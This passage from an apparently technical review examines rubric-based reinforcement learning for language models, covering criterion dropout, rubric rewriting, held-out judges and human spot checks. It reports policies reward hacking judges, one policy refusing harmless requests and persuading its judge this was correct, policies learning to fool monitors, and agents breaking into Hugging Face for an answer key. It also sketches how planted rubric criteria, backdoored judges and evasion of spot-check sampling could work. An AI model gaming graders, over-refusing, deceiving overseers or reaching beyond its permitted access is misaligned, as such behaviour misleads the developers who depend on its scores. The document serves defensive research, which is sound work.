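| Science | 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
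| Science | 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline in scores, since the peaks were similar with and without it. In the largest science run, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The advantage lasted through two full passes over the training prompts.

Dropping criteria did not help in two settings. The smallest model did no better on medical prompts when Yang and colleagues dropped half the criteria, and the largest did slightly worse (27.7%) when they dropped 60%. They suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer.

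The medical gains may also be partly chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of the dropout settings in the table, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts with half the criteria dropped. The first run scored 26.2%, and the second scored 23.1%, about the same as the single run without dropout. No medical gain is larger than the 3.1-point difference between these two runs. The gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points in the largest science runs are harder to dismiss as chance, although each comes from a single run.

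### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropout works less well when several criteria cover the same requirement. One of the medical prompts is about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, an injury, and three criteria in its rubric concern the upper age limit. If each has an even chance of being dropped independently, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A variant, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording before training and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time.

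Block Dropout beat ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, for the 4-billion-parameter medical model, is doubtful. Yang and colleagues had two runs of each version for that model and compared the later ones, but in the earlier pair ordinary dropout was ahead, 26.2% to 25.1%.

### Why noise might help

Suppose $\delta_{j,i}$ is the judge's decision on criterion $j$ for response $i$, minus the group's average on that criterion. Before standardization, the response's lead over its group is $u_i=\sum_j w_j\delta_{j,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead has the mean and variance

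$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)]=(1-f)\,u_i,\qquad \operatorname{Var}[u_i(m)]=f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,\delta_{j,i}^2$$

On average, dropout shrinks every response's lead by the same factor, so it does not change which responses training favors. But it adds noise to those leads, and it adds more when a lead depends on one heavy criterion than when the response is slightly better on many. This noise may make the model slower to learn tricks that satisfy a single criterion, though Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

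### Rubrics rewritten during training

Dropout uses only criteria that are already in the rubric, so it can't fix an omission. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds new criteria during training. Before each update, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses to a prompt, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version or the starting model. It turns the differences into about eight criteria, which are added to the human-written rubric for that prompt. The new criteria are meant to catch habits that the rubric's writers did not foresee, such as praising the answer's own relevance.

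In *DR Tulu*, GPT-4.1 reads all the responses to a prompt, together with the search results behind them, and writes criteria for both strengths and faults. A criterion can, for example, penalize answers that copy their sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The initial criteria stay in place throughout, but the system deletes any added criterion that gave every response the same score and, of the rest, keeps a limited number whose scores vary most. Without the added criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower. A weaker model could also write the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, replaced the OpenAI models as both writer and judge, the average on four benchmarks was 58.3 instead of 59.6.

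*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. Both use the same base model, each with its own small set of additional weights. The writer gets a higher reward for criteria that separate the policy's responses, differ from one another, resemble a reference rubric and help the policy revise its answers.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes less of the rubric at a time. GPT-5.4 can replace a criterion only when all eight responses to a prompt get full marks on it, and it replaces at most three criteria at once. The judge then scores the same responses on the new criteria. This raised the number of calls to outside models by 7.8%.

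The next table compares fixed and changing rubrics in these last two studies and in Rezaei and colleagues' work. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain general requests, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions.

| Writer of the new criteria | Test | Fixed rubrics | Changing rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | AlpacaEval, win rate | 46.4% | 55.0% |
| o3-mini | Arena-Hard, win rate | 52.4% | 56.5% |
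| o3-mini | GPQA-Diamond, accuracy | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| Model trained with the policy, 4 billion parameters | HealthBench-Hard, share of points | 27.8% | 36.6% |
| Model trained with the policy, 8 billion parameters | HealthBench-Hard, share of points | 38.3% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Video scripts, score out of 100 | 72.0 | 75.8 |

Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. Correcting for answer length shrinks the AlpacaEval gain from 8.6 points to 2.4. Ding, Huang and colleagues used one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, for both training and evaluation, so their policy may have learned some of that judge's weaknesses. In the video-script study, GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and scored the final scripts, but human raters also preferred the scripts from the changing rubrics, by 38 pairs to 13, with 9 undecided.

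Rewriting rubrics during training also did worse than keeping them fixed when other researchers tested it. Ding, Huang and colleagues tried the o3-mini method on their 4-billion-parameter model, which then earned 8.0% of the points on HealthBench-Hard, far below both the model trained with fixed rubrics and the untrained model (22.5%). Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts and got 70.4, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. These results show that changing the rubric is not reliably better than keeping a good one, although a method may perform worse when a rival team adapts it.

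### A planted criterion under dropout and rotation

None of these studies included a sabotaged rubric, so the effect of dropout on a planted criterion has to be inferred. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is planted. With the full rubric, a response that satisfies the planted criterion gains 0.10 at every step. If dropout removes half the criteria, the planted one counts in only half the steps, but it adds 0.20 when it does because it is then one of five, so the average gain is still 0.10.

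Group standardization complicates this, but it doesn't make the defense work. Suppose only response A satisfies the planted criterion, only response B satisfies one of the legitimate criteria, and all four responses in the group score the same on each of the other eight criteria. With the full rubric, A and B both have an advantage of +1. With half the criteria dropped, both average +0.54. Dropout slows the learning of good and bad behavior alike, because it removes criteria at random, whether they are planted or legitimate.

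Rotating whole rubrics gives better protection. Suppose five authors each independently write a rubric of ten equally weighted criteria for every prompt, and the developer picks one of the five rubrics at random each time the prompt comes up. A criterion planted by one author then counts in only a fifth of the steps, and its weight in those steps stays at one tenth. The table compares this with other arrangements. Its last column gives the average advantage of a response that is the only one in a group of four to satisfy the planted criterion, when all four tie on the other criteria.

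| Arrangement | Steps with the planted criterion | Share of the score in those steps | Average share over all steps | Average advantage in a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed rubric | All | 10% | 10% | +1.73 |
| One rubric, half the criteria dropped | Half | 20% | 10% | +0.87 |
| Five rubrics combined into one | All | 2% | 2% | +1.73 |
| Five rubrics in rotation | One fifth | 10% | 2% | +0.35 |

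Combining the five rubrics into a list of 50 criteria reduces the planted criterion's share of the score as much as rotation does, but the criterion is then present at every step and determines the update whenever responses tie on the others. Ties should be rarer with 50 criteria than with ten, but they can still be common. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trained one model to alternate between answering prompts and writing rubrics on a fixed schedule. By step 1,000, all the responses had identical scores on 44% of the test prompts, even though the rubrics kept changing.

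Rotation may be most useful against rare behavior. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, no flaw took hold unless it initially earned an undeserved reward for at least about two responses per step. If 2% of 256 responses satisfy a planted criterion, about five benefit at each step under a fixed rubric, 2.6 under dropout and one under rotation. The two-response threshold is only a rough guide, because in those experiments a single mistake by the judge could give a response the entire reward.

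Rotation may only delay the damage when the compromised rubric rewards a common behavior. Suppose one of five rubrics is compromised and rewards naming a brand of medicine. Training then reinforces the habit in a fifth of the steps and does little to remove it in the rest, unless one of the other four rubrics happens to penalize brand names or unnecessary detail.

An attacker can also weaken dropout by planting several versions of the same criterion. If three of the ten criteria reward the same behavior and dropout removes exactly five, at least one of the three remains in 11 of 12 steps. Block Dropout would catch copies with similar wording, but an attacker could word them differently.

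Rotation can fail if all five authors draft their rubrics with the same language model or work from the same altered instructions, because every rubric could then include the same planted criterion. Rotation also requires five times as much rubric writing, though the amount of judging stays the same. Neither rotation nor dropout helps against a backdoored judge that credits every criterion when its trigger appears, because the judge would do the same with any rubric.

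### The rubric writer as a new point of attack

A model that rewrites rubrics can spread a planted criterion much faster than a human author could. In the systems that use o3-mini, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.4, one model writes the new criteria for every prompt, and those criteria affect the reward before anyone reads them. Whoever controls that model or its instructions can influence the whole training run.

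The writer also reads text from less trusted sources, including the policy's responses, which could contain instructions to the writer just as they could to a judge. In *DR Tulu* it also reads search results, so an outsider could try to influence the rubric by publishing a web page. DR Tulu's rule for keeping criteria could then help the attacker, because it favors criteria whose scores vary most. A yes-or-no criterion varies most when half the responses satisfy it, so a planted criterion for a habit that appears in half the responses would outlast many legitimate ones.

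Rewriting is also unlikely to remove a criterion that somebody planted in the original rubric. DR Tulu never deletes its initial criteria. Rezaei and colleagues tell the rubric writer to look for differences that the rubric does not cover, so it has little reason to question a behavior that a planted criterion already rewards. Tian and colleagues' method can replace a planted criterion, but only once every response satisfies it. By then the policy has already learned the behavior, and replacing the criterion may not undo the damage. At the end of their training runs, 90.4% of newly written scripts still got full marks on the criteria that GPT-5.4 had replaced.

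A rubric writer might still notice an unwanted habit and add a criterion against it. But *RubricArmor* (2026) points out that changing rubrics during training adapts them only to behavior the policy has already shown.

Using the policy's own model as the writer avoids dependence on an outside supplier, but Ding, Huang and colleagues warn that it could amplify biases that the writer and the policy share. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoRubric*, a separate project despite the similar name, that such a writer can also get worse without sabotage. Their policy wrote its own additional criteria, and human annotators checked the ones it had accumulated for 20 medical prompts. The share of invalid criteria, such as those with factual errors or arbitrary style demands, rose from 12% after the first pass through the data to 39% after the fourth.

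When a frozen copy of the starting model screened new criteria, the share of invalid criteria rose only from 1% to 5%. Such screening is a sensible precaution against accidental errors, although this screener agreed with the human annotators only 78.5% of the time. It would do little against someone who had tampered with the starting model, because the model writing the criteria and the model screening them would share the same flaw.

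A developer could instead limit how much of the rubric the writer can change. Tian and colleagues allow at most three replacements per revision, so in a rubric with eight equally weighted criteria, one revision can change a response's score by at most 0.375. But the new criteria can still determine the entire update if responses score the same on the other five. Human approval of every revision would be a stronger safeguard but slow, since one set of training runs for the three types of video script produced 3,336 revisions.

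## Judges and rubrics kept out of training

A developer can have a held-out judge or rubric, one that never affects training, score the policy's responses. Unlike rotation and dropout, this leaves the reward unchanged. It can reveal a fault in the training grader only if the held-out grader does not share that fault.

### Three judges that never set the reward

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science prompts, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they saved a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) and had it answer 300 test prompts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers with the same rubrics as the training judge.

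To see what training was teaching the policy, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at *newly credited* criteria, which the training judge credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the one before. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three held-out judges reject:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,J_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,N_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of criterion $j$ for prompt $i$, $N_{ij}$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and $J_{ij}$ is 1 if all three held-out judges reject it. Suppose the training judge newly credits three of the fever criteria: dose by weight (5), no aspirin (4) and fluids (3). If all three held-out judges reject only the dose criterion, the exploitation rate is 5/(5 + 4 + 3), or 42%.

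| Prompts | Training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | Strong | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge that wrongly credits a tenth of all criteria can therefore be wrong about most of the criteria for which the policy gains credit. Some of these errors are probably chance, because the policy writes new answers at each checkpoint and the judge happens to credit some of them wrongly. So the rise in the share of new credit that is wrong is better evidence of reward hacking than the level of that share. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 points with the weak judge on medical prompts.

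The difference also appeared on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain, although the paper's text gives a quarter. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the errors were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the errors, the judge gave full credit to a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. A stronger judge thus makes fewer errors but still makes every kind, and the held-out judges may make some of the same ones. Because the exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, it leaves out any error that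 even one held-out judge repeats.

The held-out judges are also not clearly better than the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement, and the held-out judges scored between 79 and 81. Some of the apparent exploitation in the strong-judge runs may therefore be mistakes by the held-out judges. A held-out judge is worth choosing carefully because judges differ most on difficult criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on grader errors, cites a comparison of 18 judges whose accuracy ranged from 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria.

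### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then used the three held-out judges to compare the original model with the medical policy trained on the strong judge. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
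|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% penalized errors or other faults. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weighting and these changes as a correlation, since they did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

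This comparison matters most when the rubric is compromised. Suppose a planted criterion rewards naming a certain brand of medicine, and the policy learns to name it. The three held-out judges would correctly agree with the training judge that the response meets the criterion, so the exploitation rate would not rise. Yang and colleagues' comparison of a training judge with a stronger one has the same limitation, because both judges read the same rubric. A held-out judge that uses the training rubric can expose a bad judge, but exposing a bad rubric requires a check with a different rubric or none.

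A rubric kept out of training may still share the training rubric's fault. HealthBench also mostly rewards inclusion, with about 76% of its weight on such criteria. The trained policy's HealthBench score rose by almost half, even though judges without a rubric found its medical answers worse. On HealthBench prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy 68% of the time, while judges without it preferred the original model 57% of the time.

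A second rubric can also lack a criterion that covers the planted behavior. If someone changed the bicarbonate rubric to reward a dose of 780 milliequivalents, the resulting answers would lose points under an independent rubric that requires 150. But if the change rewarded naming a brand, and the independent rubric had no criterion about brand names, the answers would lose no points. A judge without a rubric might notice the brand name, or might take it for a helpful detail.

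Judges without a rubric still need instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to rate the five qualities in the table before giving an overall rating, and to pay special attention to false claims. These instructions make the judges look for padding and errors, which the training rubrics mostly left out. Anyone who could edit them could weaken the check, so the instructions need the same protection as a rubric.

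### A check based on the policy's own probabilities

Grading 300 responses with three frontier judges takes 900 calls per checkpoint, even if each judge grades a whole rubric in one call. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a measure that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the policy's own instructions, let it write ten responses to each prompt, and calculated how probable the policy finds those responses with and without the rubric in view:

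$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Each $\ell$ is the average log-probability of a response's tokens. If the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy produces much the same answers with or without the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the held-out judges' scores (0.91 to 0.97). It came closest to zero within 100 steps of the held-out judges' highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated that training should stop.

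If the policy's training score kept rising after the gap had stopped closing, that could signal a tampered judge. But a trigger of a few words would hardly change an average over hundreds of tokens. The gap is even less suited to finding a tampered rubric. A policy that can see a planted criterion will usually follow it, so learning to follow it without the rubric would tend to close the gap, which looks like progress. Dangerous criteria might be an exception, because the instructions tell the policy to stay truthful and safe even if a criterion demands otherwise. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test either kind of tampering.

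### Repeated use and leaks

A held-out check loses some independence whenever a developer uses it to choose between checkpoints. The choice favors lucky scores, as it does among $K$ responses, and the same limit applies. With 19 checkpoints, the winner's score exceeds its true value on average by at most $\sqrt{2\ln 19}$ standard errors, or about 2.4.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 training runs. They used half of the test questions to choose the most accurate checkpoint, then compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was ahead by 1.33 percentage points on the questions used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the others. These runs used fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning may differ because the policy can get much worse late in training.

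Selection does not always inflate the result. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a similar test with eight checkpoints and 100 prompts, where scores on the unused half matched the reported ones. Inflation should be greatest when many checkpoints are nearly tied. A developer can avoid it by choosing checkpoints with one held-out set and keeping another for the final evaluation. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar separation for prompts and programs that developers tune on a benchmark.

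A check's prompts and rubrics can also leak. The policy can learn to pass the check if they get into the training data, and an attacker who sees them can write a planted criterion that the check will miss.

A vendor that writes both training and held-out rubrics could lose both in one breach, and vendors that supply several AI developers are obvious targets. In 2026, Mercor, which hires experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach. Reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets were unconfirmed, according to Fortune (2026). According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach may have revealed labeling protocols and the criteria that developers use to select data. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged price of $1 million for nonexclusive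 use of the stolen data. None of these sources mentions held-out rubrics.

Outside evaluators are targets too. METR (2026), which tests frontier models, reported that attackers probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through an access point left open by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information. The policy itself may also look for the answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a benchmark's answer key.

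Sometimes a contract gives the developer access to the check. OpenAI commissioned much of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 problems whose solutions it would not receive. Rubrics could be withheld in the same way. The developer would get the prompts and send back the policy's responses, and an outside evaluator would grade them with a rubric that the developer never sees.

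Keeping a check private means fewer people can find its mistakes. When Epoch AI updated FrontierMath in June 2026, it addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

### When the check becomes part of the reward

The most direct way to lose a held-out judge as an independent check is to train on its scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training on a judge that has learned from the held-out judge can have the same effect. They trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, trained policies on the small judges' scores, and used GPT-OSS-120B only to check the policies.

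Some of the small judges had learned only to predict GPT-OSS-120B's scores. Policies trained on them earned nearly the highest possible score from the training judge, while GPT-OSS-120B's ratings fell, so the check worked. Other small judges had also learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. Policies trained on these judges also got high ratings from GPT-OSS-120B, but not by giving good answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies and found that it consistently refused harmless requests and persuaded the judge that refusing was correct.

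This policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A held-out judge from another developer might have been harder to fool, but the study did not include one in this test.

Measuring how well the two judges agree would not have revealed the problem. The 4-billion-parameter judge trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning scored 85.9 for agreement with it, where 100 is perfect. A judge of the same size trained to reason without those examples scored 85.1, yet with that judge, checking against GPT-OSS-120B still exposed the reward hacking. Developers who train a small judge on a larger one's reasoning therefore need to record what each judge was trained on, and should not use the larger judge as their only check.

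A policy can learn to fool a held-out judge even without such a connection. Wong and colleagues penalized a policy whenever a judge caught it cheating on coding tasks. In the runs they examined, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges from other developers fell by 30% to 34%. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), tricks that worked on two Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, but tricks learned from the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled it. A held-out judge may therefore be less useful when the training judge is good, because the two judges are more likely to share the flaws that remain.

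### Behavior outside the test prompts

Even an independent judge with a sound rubric can assess only the responses it sees. Wang and colleagues trained one medical policy with a bonus for warm closings and another without a bias. The policy trained with the bonus did worse on HealthBench, but the two scored about the same on Arena-Hard's general questions (10.7 and 10.6).

Behavior that depends on a trigger is even harder to find. If the trigger appears in a share $p$ of prompts, a random sample of $n$ prompts contains none of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a trigger in one prompt out of 1,000, a check with 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. A check needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once, and a single bad response among 3,000 changes the average score by at most 0.0003. An attacker can also choose a secret word that ordinary users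 never write, and then a larger sample of ordinary prompts would not help.

However, a policy can learn such behavior from the reward only if the trigger appears during training. A held-out judge is therefore more likely to encounter the trigger if it re-grades responses from the training run than if it grades only responses to separate test prompts. The developer would then need to read the responses on which the held-out judge and the training judge disagree most, since an average would hide a few bad ones. This check would miss behavior that came from tampered fine-tuning data if its trigger never appeared in reinforcement learning. No experiment has tested how well either kind of held-out check finds a planted trigger in rubric-based training.

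## Human spot checks of judge scores

People who re-grade a sample of the judge's decisions can catch errors that a training judge and a held-out judge share, because people did not learn from the same data as the judges. The developer can use the results to detect a bad judge, or to estimate how far off the judge's scores are on average and correct them.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose a share $p$ of the judge's decisions are bad and reviewers re-grade $n$ decisions chosen at random. As in the search for a rare trigger, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad decision is

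$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Reviewers also have to recognize the bad decisions they re-grade. If they notice only half, $p$ is effectively halved. The table shows how many decisions they need to re-grade for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one.

| Share of decisions that are bad | Reviewers notice all | Reviewers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers assume that bad decisions occur independently. A backdoored judge might instead credit every criterion whenever the trigger appears. With 30 criteria per rubric, 299 decisions could come from only ten responses, so reviewers would have ten chances to encounter the trigger. Checking one decision from each of 299 responses avoids this problem.

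One bad decision is weak evidence of tampering, because uncompromised judges also make mistakes. Even the stronger training judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues wrongly credited about 5% of criteria before training. If tampering raises the error rate from 5% to 6%, reviewers need to re-grade about 5,600 decisions for a 95% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If reviewers already disagree with an uncompromised judge on 20% of decisions, they need to re-grade about 17,600 to detect a rise to 21%.

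Reviewers should count the judge's errors and check what they have in common. Three errors that all give credit for naming the same brand of medicine suggest tampering, even if the total number of errors is normal.

Old human labels can also reveal whether a provider has changed a rented judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran HealthBench's judge, GPT-4.1, on 3,000 responses that physicians had graded. The judge's agreement with the physicians, measured by macro-F1, was 0.707, compared with 0.709 originally. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. A clear drop would have pointed to a change in the judge, but this test can't find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the old responses.

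Judges sometimes change during a project. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the judge became more likely to return a verdict of fabrication partway through data collection. The researchers had it re-judge a sample, but with about 62 items per condition, they could not rule out that the shift had affected some conditions more than others.

### How often people agree

Physicians disagree about medical answers often enough to hide a small amount of tampering. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. At least two physicians graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own evaluation, physicians agreed with each other, and with the model, 55% to 75% of the time.

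Removing unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences in leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in decisions, and dropping the votes of seven outliers reduced the rate of splits by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so clearer prompts should make spot checks a little more reliable.

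*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a newer Chinese benchmark, compares judges with two separate groups of physicians. Both groups made the same 82,500 decisions. Macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the responses. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups. A small judge trained on physicians' decisions averaged 0.826, so it agreed with the physicians more than the two groups agreed with each other.

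Agreement between automated judges and humans varies widely by task. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95% of 3,864 rubric items. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), which compares pieces of professional work, experts agreed with one another 71% of the time and with an automated grader 66% of the time. Each comparison took the experts more than an hour on average.

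A high overall agreement rate with reviewers can also hide poor scoring on one criterion. If a judge is always wrong about one of 30 criteria, its overall agreement falls by only about 3 points. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking judges against physicians separately for each criterion, and cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced human ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

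### Which decisions to check

Random sampling requires many checks when bad decisions are rare. Suppose 1% of decisions are bad, and 60% of the bad ones are among the 10% of decisions on which a panel disagrees. Then 6% of the decisions in that group are bad, so checking 49 decisions from the group gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Random sampling from all decisions would take 299 checks to reach the same chance.

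But as with Kohli's panel, this misses errors that all the judges share. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge comments on students' computer programs, and more than a quarter of the invalid comments were judged valid by all 14.

An attacker who knows how the developer chooses decisions can also try to keep the bad ones out of the sample.

| Decisions that reviewers check | Errors they are likely to find | How an attacker could avoid them |
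|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Any common error | Keep bad decisions rare |
| Judges disagree | Errors by one judge | Alter the rubric, which every judge reads |
| High scores | Undeserved credit | Make the judge reject good responses |
| Sensitive topics | Errors with serious consequences | Choose a topic that is not on the list |

Checking high scores can also miss mediocre responses that receive a large advantage from group standardization. It is therefore better to check the responses with the largest positive and negative advantages.

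Random sampling is the hardest method for an attacker to evade, but it can be slow to find rare bad decisions. If 0.1% of decisions are bad, reviewers who check 300 random decisions a week need ten weeks for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. By then the policy may have learned the behavior those decisions reward. The developer should draw the sample only after recording the judge's decisions, because anyone who knew the sample in advance could make the judge score it correctly.

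A sensible compromise is to check some decisions at random and others by risk, but the developer must then weight the results by how common each kind of decision is. Suppose a panel disagrees on a tenth of decisions, and the judge is wrong on 20% of those and 2% of the rest. The judge's overall error rate is 3.8%, but if reviewers check equal numbers from both groups, an unweighted average gives 11%.

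### Correcting the judge's scores

Jain and colleagues show how a small set of human labels can correct a lenient judge. They had 14 models each write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judge the comments of all 14. People labeled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of those comments invalid.

Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. If $g$ is the true share of valid comments, $v^+$ the share of valid comments that a judge accepts and $v^-$ the share of invalid ones that it catches, the judge accepts a share

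$$P=g\,v^+ + (1-g)(1-v^-)$$

With $v^+=0.96$ and $v^-=0.25$, the judge accepts 94% of comments when 92.5% are valid, and still accepts 88% when only 60% are valid. A large decline in quality therefore looks like a small one. Solving for $g$ gives the correction:

$$g=\frac{P+v^--1}{v^++v^--1}$$

In this example the denominator is 0.21, so an error of one point in $P$ becomes an error of almost five points in $g$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that this is why weak judges need more human labels for calibration.

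Jain and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the share of valid comments. One was a *minority veto*, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. Another was a regression that jointly estimates $g$ for every model and $v^+$ and $v^-$ for every judge by finding the values that best match the judges' acceptance rates and the available human labels.

| Method | Maximum error, in percentage points |
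|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote, with 9.7% of verdicts missing | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing most missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Regression without human labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with five labeled datasets | 1.2 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. When five labeled datasets go into the regression, only one is left for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six errors, each for a single model, while the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six errors. The labeled models were also similar, with 86.5% to 95.4% of their comments valid. Predicting each model's share of valid comments from the average of the other five, without any judge, would give an average error of about 2.3 points.

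The veto estimates the average well partly because its mistakes mostly cancel out. It wrongly rejects 4.5% of valid comments (about 4.2% of all comments) and wrongly accepts 69% of invalid ones (about 5.2% of all comments), so its estimate is only about one percentage point too high. In training, however, a policy would still earn rewards for most of its bad comments.

Correcting the average doesn't repair the training reward either, because group standardization cancels any uniform shift or rescaling of the scores. A developer can use the corrected average to decide when to stop training, but fixing the reward requires a better judge or rubric. Human labels can help with that too. Zheng and colleagues trained their small judge on about 52,000 physician decisions, which raised its average macro-F1 from 0.777 to 0.826.

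The regression assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it grades. Reinforcement learning tends to break this assumption, because the policy learns to write bad responses that the judge accepts. Suppose a judge catches 50% of bad responses at calibration but only 25% later in training, and accepts 96% of good ones throughout. If 60% of the policy's responses are good at that later point, the corrected estimate is 82%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows different error rates for different groups of responses, but a developer would still need fresh labels as the policy changes.

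### How many human labels a judge can save

A correction can avoid any assumption about stable error rates if people label a random sample of the current policy's responses. The developer takes the judge's average score on many responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labeled ones:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde s_j)$$

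Here $\tilde s$ is the judge's score, $s$ the human score, $N$ the number of responses with only a judge score and $n$ the number that people also labeled. If the judge accepts 94% of responses in both sets and people accept 88% of the labeled ones, the corrected estimate is 88%. As long as the human labels are right and the sample is random, the estimate is correct on average even if someone has tampered with the judge.

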